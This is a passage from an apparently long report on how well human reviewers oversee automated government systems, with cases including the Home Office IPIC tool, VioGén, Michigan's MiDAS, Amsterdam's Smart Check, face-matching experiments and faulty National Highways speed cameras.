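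Requiring officials to explain rejections helps developers learn what the tool gets wrong and discourages officials from ignoring it out of laziness or prejudice. But the Home Office could get the same benefit without favouring acceptance if it also asked for reasons for some randomly chosen acceptances. This would also record why officials accepted those recommendations. According to Privacy International, lawyers for people in immigration detention say that officials sometimes accept IPIC's recommendations without giving any reasons.

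In the ICO's *Decision notice* (2024), the Home Office says that IPIC only helps to prioritise work. It says it sets no targets for accepting or rejecting recommendations and encourages staff to reject unsuitable ones. Accepting a recommendation doesn't start the action, because an official still has to enter it in the main casework system. IPIC does not recommend whether to grant bail or refuse an application. The Information Commissioner accepted this account in a dispute over whether the Home Office could withhold documents, but the notice doesn't examine how officials behave when they use the tool.

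The extra step in the casework system is a safeguard only if officials think again before taking it, rather than treating it as data entry. The Home Office could check whether they do by counting how often officials accept a recommendation and then decide not to go ahead.

Privacy International also disputes how limited the tool's role is, because the training materials mention bail conditions and returns, the official term for removals from the country. The Home Office won't publish the full list of actions that IPIC recommends. It argues, as the Dutch government did over SyRI, that people would use the information to avoid enforcement. A list of actions alone wouldn't show anyone how to avoid selection, so this argument is less plausible for the list than for the detailed rules. If migrants knew exactly what gave a case low priority, some would try to arrange it.

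In August 2025 Privacy International complained to the Information Commissioner about IPIC and a second tool, which is used for reviewing the electronic tagging of migrants. Its *Complaint against the UK's automated recommendation tools in immigration operations* argues that human review is so weak that some decisions may be solely automated. Computer Weekly reported that the Commissioner could stop the Home Office from using the tools unlawfully. In late May 2026, Privacy International's page on the complaint still showed no outcome. *Automated Discrimination* (Chiusi, 2026), a report for the Open Rights Group published in October, lists IPIC among the tools that the Home Office is using or testing.

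### What an acceptance rate can prove

Critics of these tools often cite how seldom officials overrule them. The best-known figure is from Spain, where police followed the VioGén software in 95% of cases. Officers answer questions about a domestic violence case, VioGén calculates the risk of another attack, and the resulting risk level determines how much protection the woman receives.

Defenders point out that if VioGén is right 95% of the time, officers who make no mistakes will accept 95% of its results. But careless officers could also accept 95% of the results from a much less accurate tool.

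Let r be the share of results that are right, a the share of right results that officials accept, and b the share of wrong results that they accept. The overall acceptance rate is ra + (1 − r)b, which equals 95% in each row of this table.

| Results that are right (r) | Right results accepted (a) | Wrong results accepted (b) | Wrong results accepted per 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 100% | 0% | 0 |
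| 80% | 100% | 75% | 150 |
| 60% | 95% | 95% | 380 |

The officials in the first row never make a mistake, while those in the last row do no better than if they chose at random which results to overrule. An acceptance rate is therefore of little use without a measurement of r or b. It is more useful for comparisons. If officers in one town accept 99% of results and those in the next town accept 80%, with similar cases and the same software, someone should find out why.

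The Spanish figure also needs care because officers could raise the calculated level but not lower it, so the 95% includes cases in which an officer thought the level was too high but had to leave it. Like IPIC's screen, this rule biases the officer's choice, but towards giving someone more protection. That is easier to defend, since a wrong increase mainly wastes police time, while a woman whose risk the police underestimate may die.

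Lobna Hemid, a mother of four, reported her husband to the police near Madrid in 2022. The VioGén software put her at low risk, the officer accepted the result, and seven weeks later her husband killed her. The New York Times reported in 2024 that, of 98 women in a review who were killed after VioGén had assessed them, 55 had been rated at low or negligible risk.

Most women VioGén assesses are in the lower categories, so many killings will occur there even if each woman's risk is small. These killings therefore don't mean that VioGén was wrong more than half the time. High scores are also hard to test. If a woman at high risk gets police protection and her former partner never attacks her, either the score was wrong or the protection worked. Still, the killings show that officers shouldn't treat a low score as a reason to stop asking questions.

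Spain introduced a new version, VioGén 2, in January 2025. It abolished the lowest category, used when the police had found no appreciable risk, so every woman with an active case is now rated at least low risk. The change removes the most misleading label, but it doesn't show how often officers notice that a result is wrong.

Some people object to scoring individuals however well officials review the scores. Jorgensen, Reilly and colleagues (2026), in *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation*, brought together 30 British police officers, community representatives and academics to judge possible uses of AI. All four groups that rated tools for predicting who will offend found the risk unacceptable, and they objected to the idea itself, not to how the police might apply it. Participants evidently found it more acceptable to select people for protection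 than for suspicion. Of the five groups that rated tools for predicting who will become a victim, three saw a medium risk and two an unacceptable one. The participants don't represent the public, because the organisers recruited mainly through a police programme on racial disparities.

### Michigan, with and without people

In October 2013, the unemployment agency in the US state of Michigan began using a system called MiDAS, which compared claims with employers' records. Where they didn't match, it could find the claimant guilty of fraud, leading to a penalty, without anyone reviewing the case.

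MiDAS produced some false mismatches because it spread a worker's earnings evenly over three months, much as Robodebt averaged income in Australia. Someone who earned $6,000 in January, lost their job and claimed benefits in March would appear to have had an income in March. The system then sent the person a questionnaire, often to an online account they no longer used. If they didn't reply within ten days, it recorded fraud. They had to repay the benefit plus a penalty of four times the amount, and the state could take the money from their wages and tax refunds.

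In August 2015 the agency stopped letting the software decide alone, and it later reviewed the cases. IEEE Spectrum, an engineering magazine, reported the results in 2018. The software had found fraud by itself in 40,195 cases, and 85% of those findings were wrong. (An earlier review of about 22,000 cases had put the share at 93%.) A person had some involvement in another 22,589 cases, and 44% of those findings were wrong.

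The error rate was about half as high when people were involved. Their involvement may not have caused the whole difference, because the agency didn't assign cases to people at random, and staff may have received the ones with better evidence. Even if it did, staff still let through almost 10,000 false fraud findings, 44% of those they took part in.

Claimants sued, and in 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court held that they could seek damages from the state for taking their property without due process. The state agreed to a $20 million settlement that year. That is about $450 for each of the roughly 44,000 false findings, although only some of the people affected were part of the settlement. Checking the cases properly at the start would probably have cost less. If an official had spent an hour on each of the 40,195 cases that the software decided alone, at $50 an hour, the state would have paid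 about $2 million.

### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair score

A fair assessment of risk scores has to include systems whose designers tried to build them well, such as Amsterdam's Smart Check. The model was meant to pick out welfare applications that deserved a closer look, which caseworkers had been doing by judgement. MIT Technology Review, the newspaper Trouw and the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports published a detailed examination of the project in June 2025.

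The city avoided most of the childcare model's faults. Smart Check used 15 characteristics, such as the applicant's assets and earlier benefit claims, and left out nationality, gender and age. The developers chose a type of model whose workings people could inspect. They tested it for bias, found that it wrongly flagged applicants with foreign nationalities more often than other applicants, and adjusted the training data until the difference almost disappeared.

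The city then tried the model on real applications in 2023. This time the model wrongly flagged Dutch citizens and women too often, and it was no better than the caseworkers at finding the applications that needed investigation. The city dropped the project, and caseworkers went on using their own judgement to choose which applications to investigate.

A council representing welfare recipients had opposed Smart Check from the start because it treated people who asked for help as suspects. The developers could reasonably answer that caseworkers were already choosing whom to investigate, and that nobody had tested the caseworkers' prejudices as thoroughly. An office could test both methods by investigating a few hundred randomly chosen applications each year, without telling the investigators which ones they were, and comparing the results with those for applications that software or caseworkers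 had picked. This would show whether either method found more errors than random selection, and whether either disproportionately selected innocent people from particular groups. The office would have to leave payments running during the investigations so that the test itself didn't harm families.

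## How often reviewers catch the system's errors

Amsterdam tested its welfare model before relying on it, and it can also test its reviewers, for example with planted alerts. Psychologists have run similar tests for decades, mostly with photographs of faces. They have found that people miss errors for several reasons, and that a remedy for one often does nothing about the others.

### Why a reviewer misses an error

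An officer who confirms a wrong face match may have noticed the difference but trusted the word "match" on the screen, which is an example of automation bias. Researchers distinguish errors of commission, in which someone follows wrong advice despite evidence against it, from errors of omission, in which someone does nothing because the system raised no alert, such as when a caseworker ignores odd payslips because the software didn't flag the claim.

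Selective adherence means following the system's advice when it fits a stereotype and doubting it when it doesn't. For example, an officer might accept a weak match with a young black man but double-check an equally weak match with an elderly white woman. An officer might also accept a wrong match because they are tired after six hours of alerts, or because the two faces are too alike for them to tell apart even when rested.

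An authority can find out which problem it has by giving reviewers the same wrong alerts under different conditions.

| Cause | How an authority can recognise it | What may help |
|---|---|---|
| Automation bias | Reviewers notice the error if they don't see the system's answer | Reviewers decide before they see the answer |
| Selective adherence | Reviewers miss more errors about some groups than about others, in equally hard cases | Hiding names and nationalities where possible, and comparing decisions across groups |
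| Fatigue | Reviewers notice the error early in a shift but not late | Shorter sessions and planted errors |
| Inability | Rested reviewers miss the error even without seeing the system's answer | Choosing more able reviewers, specialist training or more information |

### What 801 volunteers made of wrong matches

*Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (Edakoth, Howard and colleagues, October 2026) tested how often people notice a wrong face match when nobody tells them what the software decided. The US Department of Homeland Security sponsored the study.

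The researchers ran four commercial algorithms on good passport-style photographs of 2,087 people, making almost nine million comparisons in all. They then selected pairs of different people that the software had wrongly matched and sorted them into three bands by threshold. At a threshold of 1 in 1,000, the software wrongly matches one in every 1,000 pairs of different people. A stricter threshold produces fewer false matches, but the remaining pairs have higher similarity scores.

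Each of the 801 untrained volunteers saw 12 pairs of faces chosen with one of the algorithms. Nine pairs, three from each band, showed different people, and the other three showed the same person on different days. The volunteers rated each pair on a seven-point scale, from absolutely certain that the people were different to absolutely certain that they were the same. They had no time limit, and most finished within ten minutes. The researchers counted "not sure" as "different".

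| Band of false matches | Accepted by volunteers | Sensitivity (d′) |
|---|---|---|
| Loosest: 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 8.5% | 1.81 |
| Middle: 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | about 10% | 1.70 |
| Strictest: 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million | 21% | 1.24 |

The volunteers recognised only 67% of the true matches. Someone can always accept fewer false matches by answering "different" more often, at the price of rejecting more true ones. Sensitivity, written d′, measures how well people tell true and false matches apart regardless of which answer they favour. If H is the share of true matches they recognise and F the share of false matches they accept, then

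d′ = z(H) − z(F),

where z converts a share into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. Here z(0.67) is 0.44 and z(0.085) is −1.37, so d′ is 1.81 in the loosest band. In the strictest band, F rises to 21% and d′ falls to 1.24. A person who answered "same" equally often for true and false matches would have a d′ of zero.

On the usual assumptions, someone with a d′ of 1.81 who saw a true match and a false match side by side would pick the true one about 90% of the time. For someone with a d′ of 1.24, the figure would be about 81%.

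Figures from Edakoth and colleagues show that detection fell from about 91% to 79% at the strictest setting, while the share of false matches that reviewers accepted more than doubled. They write that detection fell by more than half, which is a larger fall than their figures show.

Volunteers also missed more errors from some algorithms than from others. In the strictest band, they accepted about 17% of the false matches from two of the algorithms and about 29% of those from the algorithm whose errors they missed most often. All four algorithms were about equally accurate, so a police force that compares suppliers only on accuracy could buy the software whose mistakes its officers are least able to spot.

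### Why a stricter threshold still leaves fewer errors

Police should not necessarily loosen the threshold so that reviewers can catch more of the mistakes. Suppose the software makes 10 million comparisons between different people.

| | Threshold of 1 in 1,000 | Threshold of 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| False matches from the software | 10,000 | 100 |
| Share that reviewers catch | about 91% | about 79% |
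| False matches left after review | about 880 | about 21 |

At the looser threshold, reviewers accept about 765 of the roughly 9,000 false matches in the loosest band, about 90 of the 900 in the middle band, and 21 of the 100 above it. At the stricter threshold, they see only those last 100 and accept the same 21. They catch a smaller share of the errors, but far fewer errors affect the public. Even if they approved every match, only 100 false ones would get through.

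The real numbers would probably be lower in both columns, because the researchers chose the highest-scoring pairs in each band, and reviewers should do better with more typical pairs. But about ten of the 100 false matches would score above every band in the study, and those might be even harder.

On these good photographs, each algorithm also missed no more than about 1% of true matches, even at the strictest threshold. The volunteers rejected 33% of the true matches they saw, although the researchers had chosen difficult ones. With photographs of this quality, a force that wants fewer wrong matches should therefore tighten the threshold before it asks reviewers to be more suspicious. This may not hold for blurred street images.

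A reviewer's confirmation is also weaker evidence of a true match at a strict threshold. Volunteers said "same" about eight times as often for true matches as for false ones in the loosest band, but only about three times as often in the strictest.

In police work, reviewers see on screen that the software has found a match. The volunteers saw no such message, so the study didn't test automation bias. They also judged single pairs, not the long lists of candidates that a search of stored images can produce.

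### Passport officers and years of practice

Older research gives little reason to expect people who compare faces for a living to do better than volunteers. In *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (White, Kemp and colleagues, 2014), Australian passport officers compared photographs with people standing in front of them and accepted 14% of the photographs that showed someone else.

In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) tested passport staff on a task modelled on their daily work. Software searched more than a million passport photographs for faces similar to an applicant's and listed eight. Staff had 18 seconds to decide which of the eight, if any, was the applicant. The applicant was in half of the lists.

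Ordinary passport officers, who checked about 60 such lists a day in their jobs, gave the right answer 48.1% of the time, compared with 47.6% for untrained people. Seven specialist examiners, who had much more training and spent much of their day analysing faces, were right 69.1% of the time. They missed the applicant as often as the other groups but were less likely to pick a stranger. Avoiding that second error is more useful if picking a stranger leads to an arrest.

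Years of service made no measurable difference to accuracy among either the ordinary officers or the examiners, but individual passport staff ranged from 20% to 85% correct. An employer could therefore gain more by testing applicants than by waiting for weak reviewers to improve. The researchers recommend testing applicants and adding test cases to the daily work. *Improving face identification with specialist teams*, a later study of the same passport task, examines how to select staff.

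Today's software is far better than the version in the 2015 test, but the reviewer's job isn't necessarily easier, because the wrong matches that better software returns look more like the person being searched for.

### When reviewers see the system's answer

To measure automation bias, researchers have to show people the system's answer, and preferably record their own answers first. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) asked 129 people to judge 78 pairs of faces, each shown for two, five or ten seconds. After each first answer, participants saw the answer of a simulated recognition system and could change their own. They knew the system was right 92.3% of the time.

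The system's help raised participants' accuracy from 65.3% to 78.9%. They would have been more accurate if they had copied its answer every time, but they overruled many of its correct answers. They also followed some of its wrong ones. Across the experiment, participants corrected a mistake 1,513 times after seeing the system's answer and abandoned a correct answer 138 times.

Those 138 reversals were 18% of the judgements in which the system was wrong. Participants switched from right to wrong in 33% of these cases when they had called their first answer a guess, compared with 7% when they had felt certain. Automation bias and inability are therefore hard to separate completely, because people who find a comparison difficult are more likely to defer to the system.

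Participants relied on the system more when they had only two seconds to look at the faces. The researchers didn't find that they accepted more of its errors, but the system made only two errors at each viewing time, too few to tell. The faces also disappeared before the system's answer came up. A police reviewer can usually look again, which ought to help them catch errors.

Fysh and Bindemann (2018), in *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, found that people followed on-screen labels even after being told to ignore them. Warning reviewers about automation bias during training may therefore achieve little by itself.

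The EDPS recommends that reviewers record their own judgement before they see the system's. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) tested variations on this idea with software that was right 92.5% of the time. In one experiment, participants saw the software's answer only if they asked for it, which they did for about a quarter of the pairs. They made fewer mistakes on pairs where the software was wrong and they hadn't asked for its answer. But they also lost its help where it was right, and their overall accuracy didn't improve.

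In another experiment, participants answered first and saw the software's answer only if it disagreed with theirs. When the software wrongly contradicted a correct answer, participants kept their answer about 84% of the time. That figure leaves out the cases in which participants had independently made the same mistake as the software and so received no warning. Including those cases, participants agreed with a wrong answer from the software in 2.8% of all decisions, compared with 2.1% when they saw its answer from the start.

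Answering first therefore protects only reviewers who can see the error. Kokje and colleagues think it suits high-risk work such as passport control, where some extra scepticism is worthwhile, but they don't recommend it everywhere.

A person and an algorithm can do better together if neither sees the other's answer. Kokje and colleagues describe earlier research that used a formula to combine one trained examiner's judgements with an algorithm's, and the combined judgements had no errors on that test. A police force could copy this by asking examiners to rate similarity before they see the software's score. If the formula's result then determined whether officers stopped someone, lawyers might ask whether a person had made the decision.

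Consistent with these results, In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI*, an overview by psychologists, reports that people and AI systems working together rarely do better than the system alone. But *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* reports that a relatively skilled group of participants did improve on the system's results, which is another reason to select reviewers by testing them.

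Background and training may also matter. An experiment in *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at the US Military Academy with the general public. The cadets changed their judgements less often after receiving advice. They also paid more attention to signs that the adviser was reliable, such as testing or a low error rate, than to whether the adviser was a person or an AI. Their military training may explain this, but the experiment didn't test that.

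### Long shifts and rare mistakes

Fysh and Bindemann cite research in which people got considerably worse at spotting mismatched faces over a single long session. This skill matters most to someone the software has wrongly flagged, because the reviewer has to notice the mismatch to prevent a wrong stop.

Rare errors are also easier to miss. White and colleagues cite a laboratory study in which people detected mismatches less well when only 10% of the pairs were mismatched. In the Homeland Security study, 75% of the pairs were mismatched, while in London at most about 1% of alerts were wrong. Police reviewers in London may well catch a smaller share of errors than the volunteers in these studies did.

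Too many false alarms can also make reviewers trust a system too little. In April 2025, two men allegedly carried guns into the Melbourne Cricket Ground, a sports stadium, past AI scanners and the guards who searched the people the scanners flagged. Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, suggest that the guards may have been tired and stopped trusting scanners that kept flagging unarmed visitors. If so, training on automation bias, the tendency to trust machines too much, would have been the wrong remedy.

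### Advice that fits a prejudice

In three Dutch experiments published in 2023, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc found no sign that people trusted an algorithm's advice more than the same advice from a human expert. In the second experiment, however, people showed selective adherence, meaning they were more likely to follow advice that matched a stereotype about an ethnic group. This happened whether the advice came from an algorithm or a human expert.

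The third experiment, which involved 1,345 civil servants, did not show this pattern. It took place shortly after the childcare benefits scandal, which the researchers think had made officials more alert to discrimination. If so, officials may become less alert as memories of the scandal fade.

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran a larger test of discriminatory advice, with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Participants made hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI system that either discriminated or was programmed to be fair. They followed the advice in 55% of cases regardless of which system gave it, according to a conference abstract by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues.

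The professionals therefore didn't filter out the discriminatory advice. They also ignored much of the fair advice and followed their own preferences instead, such as a belief that some nationalities are more reliable, according to the EU Policy Lab (2024). The fair system reduced gender bias but not nationality bias. If an authority corrects its software but does nothing about its reviewers' biases, the reviewers may reintroduce some of the discrimination.

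Earlier experiments on risk scores had similar results. In 2019, Ben Green and Yiling Chen asked people to predict outcomes with an algorithm's help. The advice made people's predictions more accurate, but they were bad at judging when to depart from it and showed racial bias in how they used it (Green 2022, *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*). American judges who see risk scores before deciding whether to release a defendant often overrule a recommendation to release. They also tend to treat black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

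Benefit offices could reduce selective adherence (following the system's advice more readily when it fits a stereotype) by hiding claimants' names and nationalities from reviewers. This can't help in face recognition checks, because the officer has to see the two faces to compare them. The authority can only plant false matches of similar difficulty for different groups and compare how often reviewers confirm them.

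### Call workers who overruled faulty scores

The most encouraging study, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020), examines how experienced call workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, responded to incorrect risk scores. These workers decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate, and they see a risk score from a program called the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. For a time, a technical fault caused the program to miscalculate some scores.

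The workers were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score behind it was wrong, even when overruling it required a supervisor's approval. They didn't know about the fault, but they had the caller's account and the family's records, so they could judge the case without the score.

A reviewer comparing two faces usually has no such independent information. This difference probably explains more of the call workers' success than any special resistance to automation bias does, so the poorer results from face matching may not apply to every kind of review.

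### Green's argument against relying on reviewers

Green, of the University of Michigan, thinks that the evidence undermines most laws on human oversight. He surveyed 41 policy documents from around the world. Twenty restrict solely automated decisions, 14 stress that officials must keep their discretion, and seven call for human involvement that is "meaningful". His argument runs roughly as follows:

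1. Governments allow risky algorithms on condition that a person oversees them.
2. People can't reliably provide the oversight that this condition requires.
3. The condition therefore doesn't prevent the harm that made people worry about the algorithm.
4. It does reassure the public, and it gives officials and suppliers someone else to blame.
5. Laws that rely on human oversight therefore make it easier to use faulty algorithms without making them safe.

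Green's example is *State of Wisconsin v. Loomis*, a 2016 case about COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will be arrested again. The Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges use COMPAS scores in sentencing as long as the judges kept their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that if scores aren't allowed to change sentences, there is no reason to use them, and if they are, the court's worries about their accuracy and fairness remain. The court relied on judges' discretion to address those worries, but judges often use it badly.

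He proposes that governments require agencies to justify an algorithm in writing before using it, rather than simply removing the reviewer. He would ban some uses altogether, including police facial recognition. For other uses, the agency would consider how much discretion the decision needs and how far tests show that the algorithm can be trusted.

Green would rely mostly on the algorithm when it is reliable and the decision needs little discretion, as might be the case for a speeding fine, because too much human involvement could make the results worse. Green would have people decide without the algorithm when it is unreliable and the decision needs a lot of discretion, and also in mixed cases unless experiments show that the algorithm helps them.

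Under Green's proposal, an agency that wanted to rely on reviewers would have to show that they could do the job. It would first test ordinary people with the algorithm in a laboratory, which is quick and cheap, and then test the officials who would use it. After adopting the algorithm, the agency would keep monitoring how those officials behaved. The public or an elected body would have to approve the plan. One of Green's models is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's approval before using surveillance technology.

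### Replies to Green

Green's second premise is too sweeping. He mentions the Allegheny call workers as an exception, and the Homeland Security study, published four years after his article, found that even untrained volunteers noticed about 80% to 90% of false matches. Much of his evidence concerns predictions, which are harder to check than photographs. His argument applies well to human review of fraud scores, fairly well to review of face matches and rather poorly to review of pictures of drivers.

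Reassurance from a reviewer is also unlikely to be the only reason governments use faulty systems. Michigan let its software accuse tens of thousands of people of benefit fraud without anyone reviewing the cases. More agencies might have done the same if legislators had dropped a requirement for human review without replacing it. Green does propose a replacement, but a legislature could easily accept his criticism and ignore the proposal.

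One might also object that the burden of proof is one-sided, because an agency would need experiments before giving its caseworkers an algorithm, but not before letting them keep choosing cases by their own judgement, as Amsterdam did.

Researchers writing in The Parliament Magazine report an experiment in which people didn't learn to disregard an algorithm's poor recommendations. Neither an explanation of the algorithm nor several rounds of practice helped. The researchers accept that people sometimes correct algorithms successfully. They criticize human oversight but want to keep it, and they want the AI Act to require tests of it. Their proposal is close to Green's demand for evidence but doesn't include his more ambitious plan for public approval.

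One of Green's arguments would hold even if reviewers caught more errors. Better review would make facial recognition easier to defend without addressing the objection that police shouldn't be able to identify anyone in a crowd.

### Who takes the blame

In 2019 the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described human operators as a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, an operator who had little control over an automated system can take the blame for its failure, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

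After Detroit police wrongly arrested Robert Williams, the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work and said facial recognition had not failed. The three companies behind the technology also blamed the people who used it. The department disciplined the detective and a commanding officer. Green doesn't dispute that the investigation was poor, but he thinks the chief and the suppliers bore more of the responsibility because they had chosen to use a badly tested system.

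Something similar happened in a more recent American case. In July 2025, after a facial recognition search, officers in Tennessee arrested Angela Lipps for bank fraud in North Dakota, a state she had never visited. She spent more than five months in jail before a judge dismissed the charges on 24 December. Vagle (2026), in *AI Agnotology, Cognitive Surrender, and Policing Accountability*, quotes the manufacturer's response that "independent corroboration by trained law enforcement professionals is required". The police should have corroborated the match, but this warning doesn't end a supplier's responsibility if it knows its customers often skip that step.

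Chiodo and colleagues discuss a death caused by a self-driving Uber test car in 2018. The car detected a pedestrian 5.6 seconds before hitting her but warned its operator only 0.2 seconds before the impact. The operator had been looking down, allegedly at a phone. Only the operator faced criminal liability, although investigators had found that Uber had a poor safety culture.

The researchers classify human-in-the-loop arrangements by how much the person can change. They borrow the idea of an oracle machine from the theory of computation. An oracle machine is a program that can pause to query an outside source, in this case a person.

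- In trivial monitoring, the person can stop the program but can't otherwise affect its result.
- In an endpoint action, the program puts one real question to the person, and the answer becomes the result. A question is real only if different answers can lead to different results.
- In an involved interaction, the program and the person can go back and forth any number of times, and each answer may change what the program does next.

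A fraud investigator performs an endpoint action when they receive a score and choose whether to close the case, ask for documents or visit the claimant. It would be an involved interaction if the investigator could also tell the program to ignore an outdated address, see the new score and then question another part of the calculation. Chiodo and colleagues think the law should require at least an endpoint action in high-stakes cases, and ideally an involved interaction.

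Chiodo and colleagues' classification doesn't fit camera fines very well. It treats a reviewer who can only approve or discard a picture as merely monitoring, because it doesn't count stopping the program as a different result. But the driver cares only whether the program stops, and reviewers in Queensland and Victoria discard most of the pictures they see. Chiodo and colleagues acknowledge that the power to stop a program can be an important safeguard. An authority can learn more from how often and how accurately a reviewer uses that power than from how many questions the reviewer has to answer.

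Their work is more useful on blame. They sort failures into five groups, according to whether the fault lies in the AI, the organisation of the work, the interface, the reviewer, or outside pressures such as bad laws. Only one group covers the reviewer's own failures, and that group includes fatigue and overload, which an employer can often prevent. A reviewer who has three seconds per picture and a confusing screen may approve a wrong fine without being the main cause of the error.

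Chiodo and colleagues also point out that the more a reviewer and a program influence each other, the better the reviewer can steer the result, but the harder it becomes to work out afterwards who caused a mistake. They suggest that courts might learn from British cases about workers who inhaled asbestos at several companies and later developed cancer. Nobody could tell which company's asbestos had caused the disease, so the court made each employer pay in proportion to the worker's exposure there. A court could similarly divide liability for a wrongful arrest between a police force and the program's supplier.

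There is still reason to hold reviewers accountable. People who expect to account for their decisions examine them more thoroughly and are less prone to automation bias, according to *Computer Says No* (2021), a paper on responsibility for algorithmic decisions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise lists accountability among the factors that appear to affect the strength of this bias. A police force could reasonably ask an officer to explain why they confirmed a match when the suspect was eight inches taller than the witness had said. If the officer confirmed a match between two faces that most people can't tell apart, the force should instead ask why its procedure allowed an arrest on that evidence.

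## How faults are reported and traced

When a police force drops a charge or a traffic office refunds a fine, it corrects one wrong alert, but the system may keep making the same mistake about other people. A systemic fault is a single defect that causes many wrong outputs, such as a clock that runs ten seconds slow or a list of parking permits with a page missing. To deal with it, an authority has to notice what separate errors have in common, find the cause, and identify the people already harmed, many of whom will never have complained.

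One corrected case rarely shows whether the error was a single lapse or a recurring fault. In the case of the Queensland driver whose phone was in a windscreen mount, a tired reviewer may have misjudged the pictures, or the software may mistake every mount of that design for a driver's lap. The official who reads his objection can't tell which, because they see only his two pictures.

### Why each record looks valid

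Suppose a speeding record gives a speed of 58 mph and a limit of 40 mph. A reviewer approves it because the speed is above the limit, the number plate is legible and the camera's certificate is in date. If the sign above the road had changed to 60 mph a few seconds earlier and the camera was still using the old limit, the record would be wrong but internally consistent. Neither more time nor a second reviewer would help find the error, as with New York's bus lane tickets.

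Some systemic faults leave visible traces, but each reviewer sees too few of them to notice a pattern. If a fault spoils one alert in 2,000 and a reviewer checks 100 a day, that reviewer sees about one bad alert a month. A careful reviewer rejects it as an oddity. Fifty such reviewers would reject about 50 identical errors a month without any of them knowing that the error was recurring.

Courts have the same difficulty. In 2023, magistrates in Kent convicted a driver who disputed a reading from a HADECS3X, a camera used on English motorways with variable speed limits, according to Road Safety Support's *Driver who challenged M25 speeding offence found guilty* (2023). Nothing suggests the reading was wrong. But a trial to decide whether one driver was speeding on one afternoon is a poor way to find out whether the same model of camera makes mistakes elsewhere.

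### From a rejected alert to a refund

Tracing a systemic fault takes roughly six steps:

1. A reviewer who rejects an alert logs the rejection and the reason. "Limit had just changed" is much more useful than "no offence".
2. Someone pools the rejections and successful appeals from every office and looks for repeats by device, place, time or group of people.
3. Testers compare the system's outputs with ground truth, meaning a reliable record of what actually happened. For a speed camera, this could be a log of what the signs displayed.
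4. The authority reports the fault to the supplier and to anyone else who uses the system.
5. It suspends the system, or the part that is failing, until the fault is fixed.
6. It searches old records for everyone affected and corrects their cases without waiting for them to ask.

Pooling can find only errors that somebody noticed. If reviewers approve every bad record because it looks valid, the pool stays empty and the authority may conclude that the system works well. The authority therefore needs to check some approved alerts against ground truth even when nobody has complained.

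### The cameras that lagged behind the signs

National Highways, the government-owned company that runs England's motorways and major A roads, changes the speed limit on some stretches to suit the traffic. Electronic signs display the limit, and nearby cameras are supposed to enforce it. The company began upgrading these cameras in 2019.

After the upgrade, the cameras sometimes lagged behind the signs. Highways News' *National Highways admits to thousands of drivers being incorrectly fined for speeding* puts the delay at around 10 seconds and gives the example of a driver who sees a 60 mph sign while the camera still applies the previous limit of 40. In *Speed enforcement on the Strategic Road Network*, a December 2025 statement to Parliament, the roads minister at the time, Lightwood, said that some drivers had too little time to respond to a change in the speed limit.

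Testing the camera or the sign alone could miss this fault. The transport minister Lord Hendy told the House of Lords that the problem came from "the interaction of two systems", according to Hansard (2026), the official record of debates.

National Highways sent the evidence in these cases to the police, who examined it before deciding whether to prosecute, according to the government's guidance *National Highways variable speed camera anomaly*. But the fault was rare in the records the police saw. National Highways found about 2,650 wrong activations among some 6 million on the affected cameras since 2021, or about one in 2,300. Spread evenly over the 22 police areas concerned, that is about two a month for each area.

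Random sampling would have been a slow way to find the fault. If a share p of records is wrong, the chance that a random sample of n records contains at least one wrong record is 1 − (1 − p)^n. When p is one in 2,300, a sample of 100 has about a 4% chance of including a wrong record, and a 95% chance requires a sample of nearly 7,000. The auditor also has to recognise the wrong record by looking up what the sign displayed at that moment. It would have been better to examine only activations within a minute of a change of limit, when a timing fault is most likely to appear. With both sets of logs, a computer could have compared all 6 million activations.

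### How one challenge became a national fault

The fault was discovered because a driver on the M5, a motorway in the west of England, challenged a speeding offence. National Highways told Auto Express, a motoring magazine, that Avon and Somerset Police had raised an individual case with it in January 2025. The company at first thought the problem affected only one place on the M5.

National Highways told the Department for Transport about the M5 fault on 10 September and said that it was examining other sites. On 13 October ministers learned that the fault was national. On 17 October the company told its supplier to stop sending data from the variable speed cameras to the police. At the average rate since 2021, the cameras would have produced about 400 more wrong activations between January and that day.

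A fault in National Highways' speeding enforcement affected 154 cameras on about 10% of the motorway and major road network, according to the Department for Transport's *Independent review on the National Highways (NH) speeding enforcement issue* (2026), which sets out the terms of an inquiry. The department chose one of its own non-executive directors, Tracey Westall, to lead the inquiry, though an outside reviewer would have looked more independent. The terms ruled out blaming or disciplining individuals, which may have encouraged staff to speak openly.

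The review was still severe when it appeared in November 2026. *Cover-up, spin and defensiveness do not breed confidence* (Ames, 2026), a blog post very hostile to National Highways, reports that the review identified ten missed opportunities to deal with the fault between the first report and the public announcement. The failings it quotes from the review include "incorrect assumptions about the cause and scale", limited use of data, "voices not heard" and a lack of pace and ownership. The review also found that senior leaders had not taken responsibility for the problem as quickly and decisively as they should have.

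Much of the harm probably came from wrongly assuming that the fault was confined to one site. That assumption gives an investigator reason to inspect that site, where they may find nothing wrong with the equipment. Asking which other cameras received the same upgrade would give them a list of 154 to test.

### What it took to put right

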